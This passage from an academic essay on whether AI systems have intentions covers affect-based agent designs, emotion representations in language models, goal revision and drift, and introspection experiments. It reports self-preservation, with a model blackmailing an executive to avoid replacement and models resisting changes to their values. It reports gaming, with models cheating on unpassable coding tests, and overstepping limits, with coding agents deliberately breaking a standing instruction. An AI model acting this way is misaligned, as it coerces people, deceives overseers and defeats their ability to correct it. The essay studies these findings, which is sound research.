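where *t* is the target level, *n* is the current level, ω is the importance of the need, and φ is a function that makes large gaps count disproportionately. If φ simply squared the gap, a gap of 0.2 would give an urge of 0.04ω and a gap of 0.8 an urge of 0.64ω, so a gap four times as large would be sixteen times as urgent. The urges then set general features of the agent's thinking, such as how fast it works and how easily it changes goals, before it evaluates the situation. Mikeda and Goertzel reserve "feeling" for the agent's state before it acts and "emotion" for its evaluation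 of the result. They note that belief-desire-intention designs lack any account of where desires come from or why they change in strength.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) concentrates on when a stored commitment should lead to action. Imagine an assistant that notices a critical warning from its user's workplace, several messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It should probably raise the warning first. If the messages are instead about the user's child being on the way to hospital, they should come first, and a colleague might deal with the warning. The assistant has the same commitments to the user's work and family in both cases, but it makes a different *appraisal* of how much the situation matters, given those commitments, the risks and the user's condition. The appraisal determines whether a commitment becomes active and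 whether the assistant should act, ask, wait or keep quiet.

An agent with many intentions must decide which of them deserves attention now, and Bratman's theory leaves open how. These designs use affect for this, and appraisal could be more flexible than a fixed threshold for reopening decisions. But the appraisal doesn't have to feel like anything to do this. Ferreira says that "affect" here is a functional term, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which proposes that artificial agents should monitor and regulate their internal condition, denies that this implies subjective experience.

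### Emotion representations in language models

Nobody designed language models to have urges or appraisals, but the models learned from text by people who had both. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for the effects of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, without naming it, and calculated the pattern of internal activity that distinguished that emotion. These patterns also became active in other settings. For example, when a user mentioned taking painkillers, the activity changed with the size of the dose.

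Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to rank 64 of them with a rating system borrowed from chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting spreadsheets 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read certain activities raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303.

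Changing the patterns also changed what the model did under pressure. In one simulated company, it read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly added. The text the model wrote while cheating sometimes showed no sign of desperation.

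Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects didn't simply follow how pleasant an emotion is. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. These patterns therefore influenced both whether the model adopted a plan and whether it could stick to one, roughly as strong emotion does in people.

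Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think it is too early to call this functional emotion. When a person is frightened, her attention narrows, she decides faster, and her body prepares to act, and these changes last as long as the fear does. In their view, Claude's patterns alter what it writes as any other information in the prompt would, without reorganising how it thinks. They also argue that a consistent pattern for each emotion looks more like knowledge of a concept, because the brain activity of people having the same emotion varies a good deal. Their point about duration is strong, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Their claim that attention doesn't narrow goes further than the evidence. A model performs a fixed sequence of operations, but the weight it gives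 each earlier word depends on its current activity, and the experiments on blackmail and cheating didn't measure that weighting.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) later found effects that do last. They had models write several passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results and reuses them for each new word. Berg and Kaiser ran the finished text through the model again and added a pattern for positive or negative states only during the passages about one zone. They then stopped adding it and asked the model which zone to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, and only the stored results differed. In five of the seven models, the choice shifted towards a zone with the positive pattern and away from one with the negative pattern, and stronger patterns had larger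 effects. In the one family of models whose training they traced, the effect was nearly absent at first and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair.

One model also had a tool for removing the pattern Berg and Kaiser had added. It used the tool on about 35% of turns when the pattern was strongly negative, about 7% when it was random, and 4–5% when it was positive. On one of these turns it also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

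Another of their results makes it less certain that the model is avoiding something unpleasant, as it appears to be. In the three models they tested, the choice of zone shifted about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own. Predictions about a stranger who had visited neither zone shifted too. The added pattern seems to have marked the *zone* as good or bad rather than recorded how things had gone for the model. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly found that Claude uses the same patterns for its own character, for the user and for people in stories. These results don't meet the standard of the view that intention requires feeling, which requires that things go well or badly for the agent itself.

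### Whether anything is felt

Sofroniew and colleagues decline to say that the models feel anything, as do Berg and Kaiser. Part of the reason is that even a complete description of what a state does seems to leave open whether being in that state feels like anything. Goldenberg and Gross unintentionally give an example. They hold that a group under threat can have a collective fear, because its attention narrows and it decides faster. The individuals may well be frightened, but hardly anyone thinks the group has a further feeling of its own.

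Apparent signs of feeling are also weaker evidence in language models than in animals. If an injured crab gives up a good shelter to avoid a shock, pain is a reasonable explanation, partly because the crab didn't learn how to behave by reading about pain. A language model is trained on many descriptions of desperate people taking extreme measures. We should expect it to form a representation of desperation that leads to such behaviour whether or not it feels desperate, so finding one is weak evidence either way.

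*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) denies that there is a gap between function and feeling. It holds that a feeling *is* a state that is good or bad for the organism, differs in quality from other such states, and takes priority over states the organism doesn't feel. The research team has built an artificial agent on these principles, with goals that arise from its own needs. Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness depends on life, concedes in a passage the paper quotes that robots could have real homeostasis, though not autopoiesis.

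If this account is right, an engineer could establish that a machine feels by showing how it works. But the account also describes the states as subjective, which is the point in dispute. Drought is bad for a tree, and the tree gives priority to conserving water, but this doesn't show that it suffers. The account would have to explain what makes a state bad from the agent's own point of view, and not just bad for its survival. It also fits language models poorly, since Claude's "desperate" pattern became more active when Claude was running short of its allowance of text, even though running out would not have damaged it.

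## Whether changing its own goals gives a system intentions

Some writers think that recent AI systems no longer just carry out other people's aims. Haidemariam, in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, contrasts older systems, which followed instructions from outside, with "agentic" ones that form, maintain and revise their own goals. But people use "updating its goals" for several different things, and most of them leave a system's final goals unchanged. So this ability may not answer the argument that goals set from outside can't ground intentions, even though a delivery robot that rewrites its own goal file seems to have had some say in what it does.

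### Five ways for a goal to change

Suppose a company asks a language agent to cut its computing costs. The agent's goals could then change in any of these ways:

1. The agent adds a subgoal. It finds forty servers that nobody uses and sets out to shut them down. The agent makes this change, and its standard is whether the step will save money.
2. The agent reorders goals it already has. The company also told it to keep the website fast, so when the site slows down, it puts speed ahead of savings for the afternoon. The agent makes the change, but it takes its sense of what matters more from its instructions and training.
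3. The agent generates a new goal in order to learn. With nothing urgent to do, it tries to find out how small a machine can run the payroll program. Nobody asked for this. The standard is roughly how much there is to discover, and it comes from the agent's design or training.
4. The agent revises a final goal after reflection. It has been treating savings as a miser treats money, as worth having for their own sake. It considers whether they are, decides that they aren't, and stops. The agent makes the change by weighing the goal against whatever else it cares about.
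5. Developers retrain the agent. They adjust the model's numbers until it tries to save electricity instead of money. The developers make the change, by their own standard, and the agent need not take any part in it.

A new subgoal is easy to mistake for a revised final goal. If the agent stops cutting costs because the company would rather have a reliable website, it was probably trying all along to do what the company wanted. In that case, cutting costs was only a means, and the agent has changed its plan, as the delivery robot does when it takes the east route.

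In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions, which helps to separate changing one's goals from acting for reasons. The first dimension, goal-directedness, has two levels. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for some state in many different situations and restores that state after a disturbance, as even bacteria do. At the higher level, a system represents how good various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose. A system without these representations has only habits. Suppose an agent has learned to run large jobs at night, when electricity is cheap, and the supplier then makes power cheaper during the day than at night. An agent acting from habit would keep running the jobs at night until enough high bills had retrained it, while a goal-directed one would switch as soon as it learned the new prices.

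Dung counts the ability to develop new goals under a different dimension, autonomy, on which cats score highly. Acting for reasons falls under yet another dimension. Dung proposes that a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, though there may be other ways to qualify. On this account, a system could keep acquiring new goals without ever acting for a reason.

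### How a program generates goals

*Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals from *motivations*, which don't themselves specify anything to achieve. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot that fits tyres to cars and has three motivations: achievement, hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. The robot has a store of known goals. It scores each set of goals by how well the set would serve its motivations, given what it is already pursuing, and adopts the highest-scoring set. With a full battery, fitting the next tyre might score 8 and recharging 1. When the battery is nearly flat, the scores might be 3 and 9, so the robot "generates" the goal of recharging. But this goal was in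 the store from the start, so the process looks more like reordering existing goals than generating new ones. Luck and d'Inverno also leave open how the motivations themselves would change.

Later systems can pursue goals that no engineer listed. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey systems that they call *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end". In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the rule that assigns rewards. An autotelic agent picks a goal and then rewards itself for reaching it. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair,

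*g* = (*z*, *R*),

where *z* is a compact description of the target and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm pushing a block, *z* might be a spot on the table, and *R* might be 1 if the block ends up within a centimetre of the spot and 0 otherwise. The robot repeats a loop:

1. It observes the situation and picks a spot.
2. It tries to push the block there and records what happens.
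3. It reinterprets its failures. If the block missed the spot and stopped near the edge of the table, the robot treats the attempt as a successful way of getting a block to the edge.
4. It calculates its own rewards and adjusts its behaviour.
5. It may also adjust how it describes goals, how it measures success and which goals it tends to pick.

In the simplest autotelic systems, engineers fix the range of possible goals and the measure of success, and the agent only chooses among those goals. More advanced agents learn both the range and the measure, but their designers still built them to seek out goals and master them.

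Whether a system sets its own goals can also depend on where we draw its boundary. Agent57, a program that learns to play video games, has a component that decides before each training game how to weigh the game's rewards against rewards for exploring. Its designers presented this component as part of the training method. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count it as part of the agent, Agent57 chooses its own goals. But redrawing the boundary doesn't change how the program works. Unless there is an independent reason to prefer one boundary, choosing goals in this sense can't be what gives a system intentions.

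### What language agents do without a task

A language model can write its goals in plain English, so nobody has to define a range of targets for it. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed a small model to propose its own tasks, carry them out and keep notes. The model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. When it did not record that it had finished a task, it tended to set itself the same one again. Like Baker's amnesiac millionaire, it could answer questions about the agent whose code was in its folder but didn't seem to realise that it was that agent.

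Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six powerful models, in three runs each, that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the eighteen runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent had the idea of letting simulated ants mark bad routes with a "negative pheromone" and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. In four runs the agent experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. Szeider attributes these preferences to the models' training data and architecture.

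*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. Thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, running on Claude Opus 4.7, each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its memory files. The agents built towers, spelled their name in cubes and went bowling with the rock. One drew a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive hourly sessions, checking a list of its earlier figures to choose a new one. Another announced a record of fifty juggling catches, noticed that the catches had been too quick to be genuine, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

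These goals had lasting effects. When Cloos and colleagues later asked the agents to build as many five-block towers as possible in an hour, eight of the thirteen built more than two, compared with two of thirteen agents that had never seen the island. The experienced agents did better because of their notes. After the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two.

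It is less clear where the goals came from. Each Eko had a file that described it as naturally curious and easily bored, and instructed it not to edit the file. But when Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without this file, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The curiosity seems to come mainly from the model's training, which would also explain why agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less, even with the file. The Eko that cancelled its record revised a standard, but it did so to juggle properly, which was already its aim.

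People also differ from most models in the goals they choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. They earned nothing extra for learning the recipes and didn't know there would be a test at the end. People chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time and repeated their previous choice 54% of the time. Most of the models repeated their previous choice more often than people did, and three of the five chose easy potions more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed more potions correctly than people did but did worse on the test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like people.

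This suggests that most of these models were less interested in learning, but not that they had fewer intentions. Someone who orders the same dish at every restaurant still intends to order it.

### Goal drift

An agent can also lose a goal without choosing to. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines *goal drift* as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent that checks other agents' answers may focus so much on letting no errors through that it rejects correct answers. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways of losing a goal. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from the material the agent is now working with. In *binding drift*, the goal and the things it concerns are both still there, but the agent has lost the connection between them. For instance, a cost-cutting agent might still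 have the instruction to shut down the idle servers and a list of all the servers, but no longer connect the instruction with the right machines.

In the main experiment on drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) had language models manage investments in a simulated fund. The instructions gave each agent one goal, either making profits or reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then came under pressure from news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch to it. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

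When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to make profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to reduce emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling them that this was their *only* goal reduced drift sharply. Drift returned in a harder version of the task, where the agents had to pursue profits first, as a means to reducing emissions later, and then recognise when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after sixteen rounds of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

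Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the drift. The first was that the agents had read too much text since their instructions. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the rounds but replaced the agents' own replies with nonsense, and the agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies increased. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

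Newer models resist the pressure but can still inherit drift from another agent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over thirty rounds in any tested model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been mismanaging. Several continued to mismanage it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

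In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for fifteen rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profits, but switched when it could reason at length before acting. The version that didn't switch may have missed the new instruction, or noticed it and kept to the old goal. We can't determine which from its trades alone.

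### Drift and decision

Someone who decides to give up a goal is still aware of it, takes something to be a reason against it, and chooses another for that reason. A record of nonsense replies contains no reason to change, so an agent that changes course because of it has not decided to. But Arike and colleagues noticed that emails with the argument that higher profits would help pension funds worked better than blunt demands for a change. This looks more like responding to a reason. They also asked the agents at the end of the hardest version what goal they were pursuing, and GPT-4o mini usually named something closer to profits. But it could have worked this out from its trades, as Tom worked out that he was ringing the bell.

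The best evidence of decisions comes from Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction was to make a payment service faster by not rechecking users' credentials before sensitive operations, while comments in the code argued that this was unsafe. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction every time. A second model read the transcripts, counting only violations the agent had explicitly planned, and found the same rise from 0% to 100%. When the researchers reversed the instruction and the comments, the agents showed little drift.

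In a different experiment, with no comments arguing against the instruction, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also broke it more often over time, but the second model found no plan by either agent to do so. Saebo and colleagues suspect that these agents failed to follow the instruction. GPT-5 mini's planned violations in the payment service were different, and "drift" is a misleading name for them. Stating a plan doesn't prove that the plan guided the agent, but the plans here matched the behaviour, and the violations increased when the comments appealed to security and not when they appealed to speed. The agent seems to have reordered its goals without revising a final one, by putting security, which it had presumably learned to value in training, above its instruction.

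*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no agreed way to tell acceptable adaptation from drift. The distinction depends partly on what an agent's commanders want. An agent could decide on a change they would reject, or drift into one they would welcome, so testing whether a change is acceptable wouldn't show whether the agent intended it.

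### Higher-order desires and self-governing policies

Frankfurt gave the best-known reason for thinking that reflection makes a goal one's own. In a 1971 essay, he described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire. This is a higher-order desire, meaning a desire about which desire moves him to act. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that when the first addict takes the drug against his will, he can truly say that the force moving him is not his own. On this view, the cost-cutting agent would make its goal its own if it considered the goal and wanted it to keep guiding what it did.

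Arike and colleagues cite experiments in which language models sometimes tried to prevent developers from changing their values, though no one had told them to. This resistance doesn't establish that the models have a higher-order desire to keep certain desires. Frankfurt's theory requires the agent to have an attitude to the goal itself, and an agent that wants only to save money has a reason to resist retraining even without such an attitude, because its successor would save less.

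Bratman explained reflection in terms of planning. His term *self-governing policy* means a standing intention about which of one's desires to treat as reasons. A man who wants revenge on a former business partner might adopt a policy of giving that desire no weight when he awards contracts. He still has the desire, but he stops planning around it. For Bratman, the policy counts as the man's own standpoint because it organises his thinking over many years and helps his other plans fit together, and because he isn't in conflict about it.

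A language agent could write such a policy in its memory, such as never treating the money saved by postponing a security update as a reason to postpone it. To work as Bratman describes, the policy would have to shape the agent's reasoning months later, in cases it hadn't foreseen, and the agent couldn't abandon it the first time someone emailed a clever argument against it. Eko's personality file had a similar subject but came from a different source. It contained a description of what the agents enjoyed and a request not to change it.

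Neither theory requires reflection for intention. Frankfurt allowed that a wanton may be very good at working out how to get what he wants. The second addict can intend to meet his dealer at six, set an alarm and borrow the bus fare without any view about whether he should want the drug. Higher-order desires and self-governing policies help explain when a person endorses what he intends, but he can intend something without endorsing it.

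### Where the standard came from

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are only more desires, so it isn't clear why they, in particular, should represent what a person really wants. A related objection applies to machines. An agent that revises a goal must use some standard, and someone else gave it that standard. The tyre-fitting robot chooses goals by its motivations, which its designers supplied. Eko's curiosity came from its training or its personality file. If the cost-cutting agent decides that savings don't matter unless they help someone, it presumably learned in training to care about helping people. It could question that standard too, but it would need another standard to do so.

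Dennett's reply about the survival machine also applies here, since people were given their standards too. A banker gives up her career to teach because she has come to think her work helps nobody. She got her concern for others from her parents, and if she ever questions it, she will rely on other things she learned to care about. Galen Strawson used this kind of regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, but even if he is right, the banker still intends to teach. Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea, replacing each plank while standing on the others, and people seem to revise their values in the same way.

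The comparison also suggests that systems differ in whether they can criticise their own goals. The tyre-fitting robot can't use its hunger to criticise its wish to achieve things, because its motivations only compete for control. A language model has learned from people who disagreed about almost everything, so it has many standards it could use to examine any one goal, though whether it ever does is an empirical question.

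### People whose goals never change

A man has spent forty years looking for a brother who disappeared in a war. He has never asked himself whether the search is worthwhile, and he couldn't give it up if he tried. Yet he intends to take tomorrow's early train to an archive. He has bought the ticket and turned down a wedding invitation, and he can say exactly why he is going. Frankfurt later argued that the things a person can't help caring about may be the most fully his own.

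A program that picked a new final goal at random every hour would change its goals far more often than this man does, but that would give us no reason to think it intended anything. So changing one's final goals is neither necessary nor sufficient for having intentions. Revising a final goal *for a reason* is better evidence of intentions, because it requires the ability to treat something as a reason, but the system must have had that ability before it revised the goal.

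### What would count as revising a final goal

An experiment on the cost-cutting agent would first have to show that saving money was one of the agent's final goals. Researchers could adapt the method of Ward and colleagues by guaranteeing everything the savings might lead to, such as the company's survival and its managers' approval. If the agent kept looking for savings, it would seem to value them for their own sake.

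The researchers would then give one copy of the agent evidence against the value of saving, perhaps that all the money goes into an account nobody will ever use, without telling it what to conclude. A second copy would get an equally long and emotional document about something irrelevant, and a third would get nonsense. If all three stopped saving, the first copy's change would probably be drift. If only the first stopped, and it started again on learning that the account was in use after all, we would have good reason to think it had changed its mind because of the evidence.

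The last step is to find out whether the old goal has gone or has only been outweighed. The researchers would give the agent a new job, with only the notes it had chosen to keep, and offer it an easy saving that would neither help nor harm anyone. The agent would take the saving if it still wanted to save money but had ranked something else higher, and wouldn't bother if it had given up the goal. A sceptic could still say that the agent must have cared all along about something deeper, such as whether money does anyone any good. But the same is true of a miser who sees that his hoard is pointless and gives it away, and we would still say that he had changed what he wanted.

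The experiments on drift did not include this last step. For GPT-5 mini, it would mean adding a task in which saving time posed no risk to security and checking whether the agent still tried to save time.

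## Whether language models have privileged access to their own states and control over them

After drifting from its assigned goal, GPT-4o mini could usually name the goal it was actually pursuing, but anyone who read the record of its trades could name it too. The surviving version of the argument about goals set from outside requires an agent to have access to its own goals that outsiders lack, and some control over them. Researchers have begun to test language models for such access and control, though mostly with states much simpler than goals.

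### A test for privileged access

A hungry woman can tell that she is hungry without watching herself, while other people have to go by her face, what she says or how quickly she eats. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) uses this example to explain privileged access in language models. A model has privileged access to a fact about its internal state if it can reliably work out that fact and an outsider who sees only its input and output can't. To test for this, researchers give the model and an outsider, usually another model, the same text and ask both about the first model's state. The first model passes if it answers more accurately than the outsider.

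Engineers can read every number inside a model, so its states aren't private. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a model that reports one of its states can still count as introspecting if engineers need more computation to find that state.

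Copies further complicate the question of privileged access. Unless someone interferes, a model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text it has processed, so a second copy given the same text will be in the same state and have the same access to it. An outsider who understood the model well enough could also, in principle, work out its state from the text. Concept injection avoids this problem by adding the activity pattern for a concept to the model's internal activations, which changes the state without changing the text.

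### The dispute over temperature

A language model gives each possible next word a score, and a program then draws one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be drawn. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much more likely they are. The probability of a word with score *s* is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). If two words score 2 and 1, the first is about seven times as likely as the second when *T* is 0.5, but 1.6 times as likely when *T* is 2. High temperatures therefore produce more varied and sometimes eccentric text.

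Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, on which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. This report did not meet the definition, and Comșa and Shanahan concluded that Gemini was imitating human writers. But they accepted as minimal introspection a case in which Gemini, running at a low temperature, judged that its temperature was low because its recent answers had been consistent and accurate. The temperature had affected the text, and Gemini used the text to reach the right answer.

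Song and colleagues object that this is like taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he hasn't introspected. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one and some for neither. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same sentence, and no more accurately than chance.

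This settles the dispute about temperature in favour of Song and colleagues, but we can learn little from it about other states. The program applies the temperature after the model calculates its scores, so nothing inside the model corresponds to the setting until its effects appear in the text. A planned rhyme is a better candidate for privileged access, because it exists inside the model before the model writes the word.

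### Models that predict and describe themselves

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of how the first one behaved. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. But models struggled to predict anything that depended on a long output, such as a story, and their training didn't help them with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Some of the same researchers who studied temperature later objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call the evidence for privileged access mixed.

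Even if the advantage is real, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model might make its prediction by running through the situation and seeing what it would say, without examining any of its own states. People may do something similar. On one philosophical account, a woman asked whether she believes it will rain answers by considering whether it will rain. Likewise, if someone asks whether she would take a job in Leeds, she may find out by considering whether to take it. So the lack of inner inspection isn't a good reason to dismiss the model's self-knowledge. But predicting what one will do isn't the same as intending to do it, since a student can expect to fall asleep in a lecture without intending to.

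An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues comes closer to an agent's ends. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights, as if a buyer cared twice as much about a flat's light as about its rent. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, which an outsider given only the question could not have done. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment had good controls but note that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring how they decide. This may not matter for knowledge of one's ends, since a woman who says she intends to learn the cello is usually remembering a decision, not observing a process as it happens. But the weights describe how a model ranks options in general, not something it is currently trying to do.

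### Noticing an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) directly changed the internal states of Claude models and asked the models about them. Lindsey set four conditions for counting a report as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register something *about* its state before reporting it. A model stimulated so that it tends to say "love" may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered anything about its own thinking. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for this last condition.

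To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activity just before it replied, and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before it mentioned the injected word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

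Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength and the best point in the model's processing, roughly two-thirds of the way through. But none of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the successes can't be luck. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often gave false alarms, as did models trained only to predict text.

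In one failed trial, a model given the concept "ocean" answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced what it wrote without the model recognising it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

### What the model notices

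Several teams repeated this experiment in 2026 with models whose internals anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers (stages of processing), Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither reported one in the trials without injection. But they named the right concept much less often, at most 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

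The models' wrong guesses were usually unrelated to the injected concept. Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Correct guesses tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones, which suggests that the injection gradually pushed the model towards the right word as it wrote. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably detect what it is, and then guess.

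Even the evidence for detection is less clear than it seems. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one of the better settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still find a genuine effect at some layers, because the model reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these claims.

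In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that a model can identify a concept injected into it. They injected a concept into a smaller Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, and stopped before asking about it, so any effect had to come from the intermediate results the model had stored. When they gave the model a list of nine concepts, its internal activity indicated the right one almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, its answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.17.

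Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept can keep affecting a model without the model recognising it, just as a man may keep humming a tune without knowing he heard it at the supermarket. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule this out.

The model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues simply asked about an injection, the probability that the model said yes was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. When they first gave it a document explaining how models might access earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. Just before the last few layers, the internal signal for "yes" was much stronger than in the model's final answer. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document made the answers less accurate.

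One explanation is that developers train models to deny having thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma3-27B detects an injection. Some of the model's features promote the answer "no" by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. When the team removed the internal pattern involved in refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The version of the model trained only to predict text lacked the ability to detect injections. In another model, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, the same stage at which Berg and Kaiser found that positive and negative patterns began to affect choices.

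So at least some models have an internal mechanism that detects interference better than their ordinary answers suggest. Singh and colleagues doubt that these models are monitoring their own states. Besides injecting concepts, they wrote prompts that pushed a model strongly towards a concept through text alone. Four models often reported these prompts as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may have been detecting that something was odd, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Such a program could be very accurate without representing anything about its own activations.

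Their objection shows that passing the outsider test isn't enough. A bank alarm responds to facts that nobody outside the bank can see, but it doesn't know that anyone has broken in. The string of apples matters more for intention, because an agent that senses only that something unusual is happening inside it doesn't know what it intends.

### Disowning a forced word

Lindsey's most relevant experiment for intention doesn't ask the model to detect interference at all. It has three steps:

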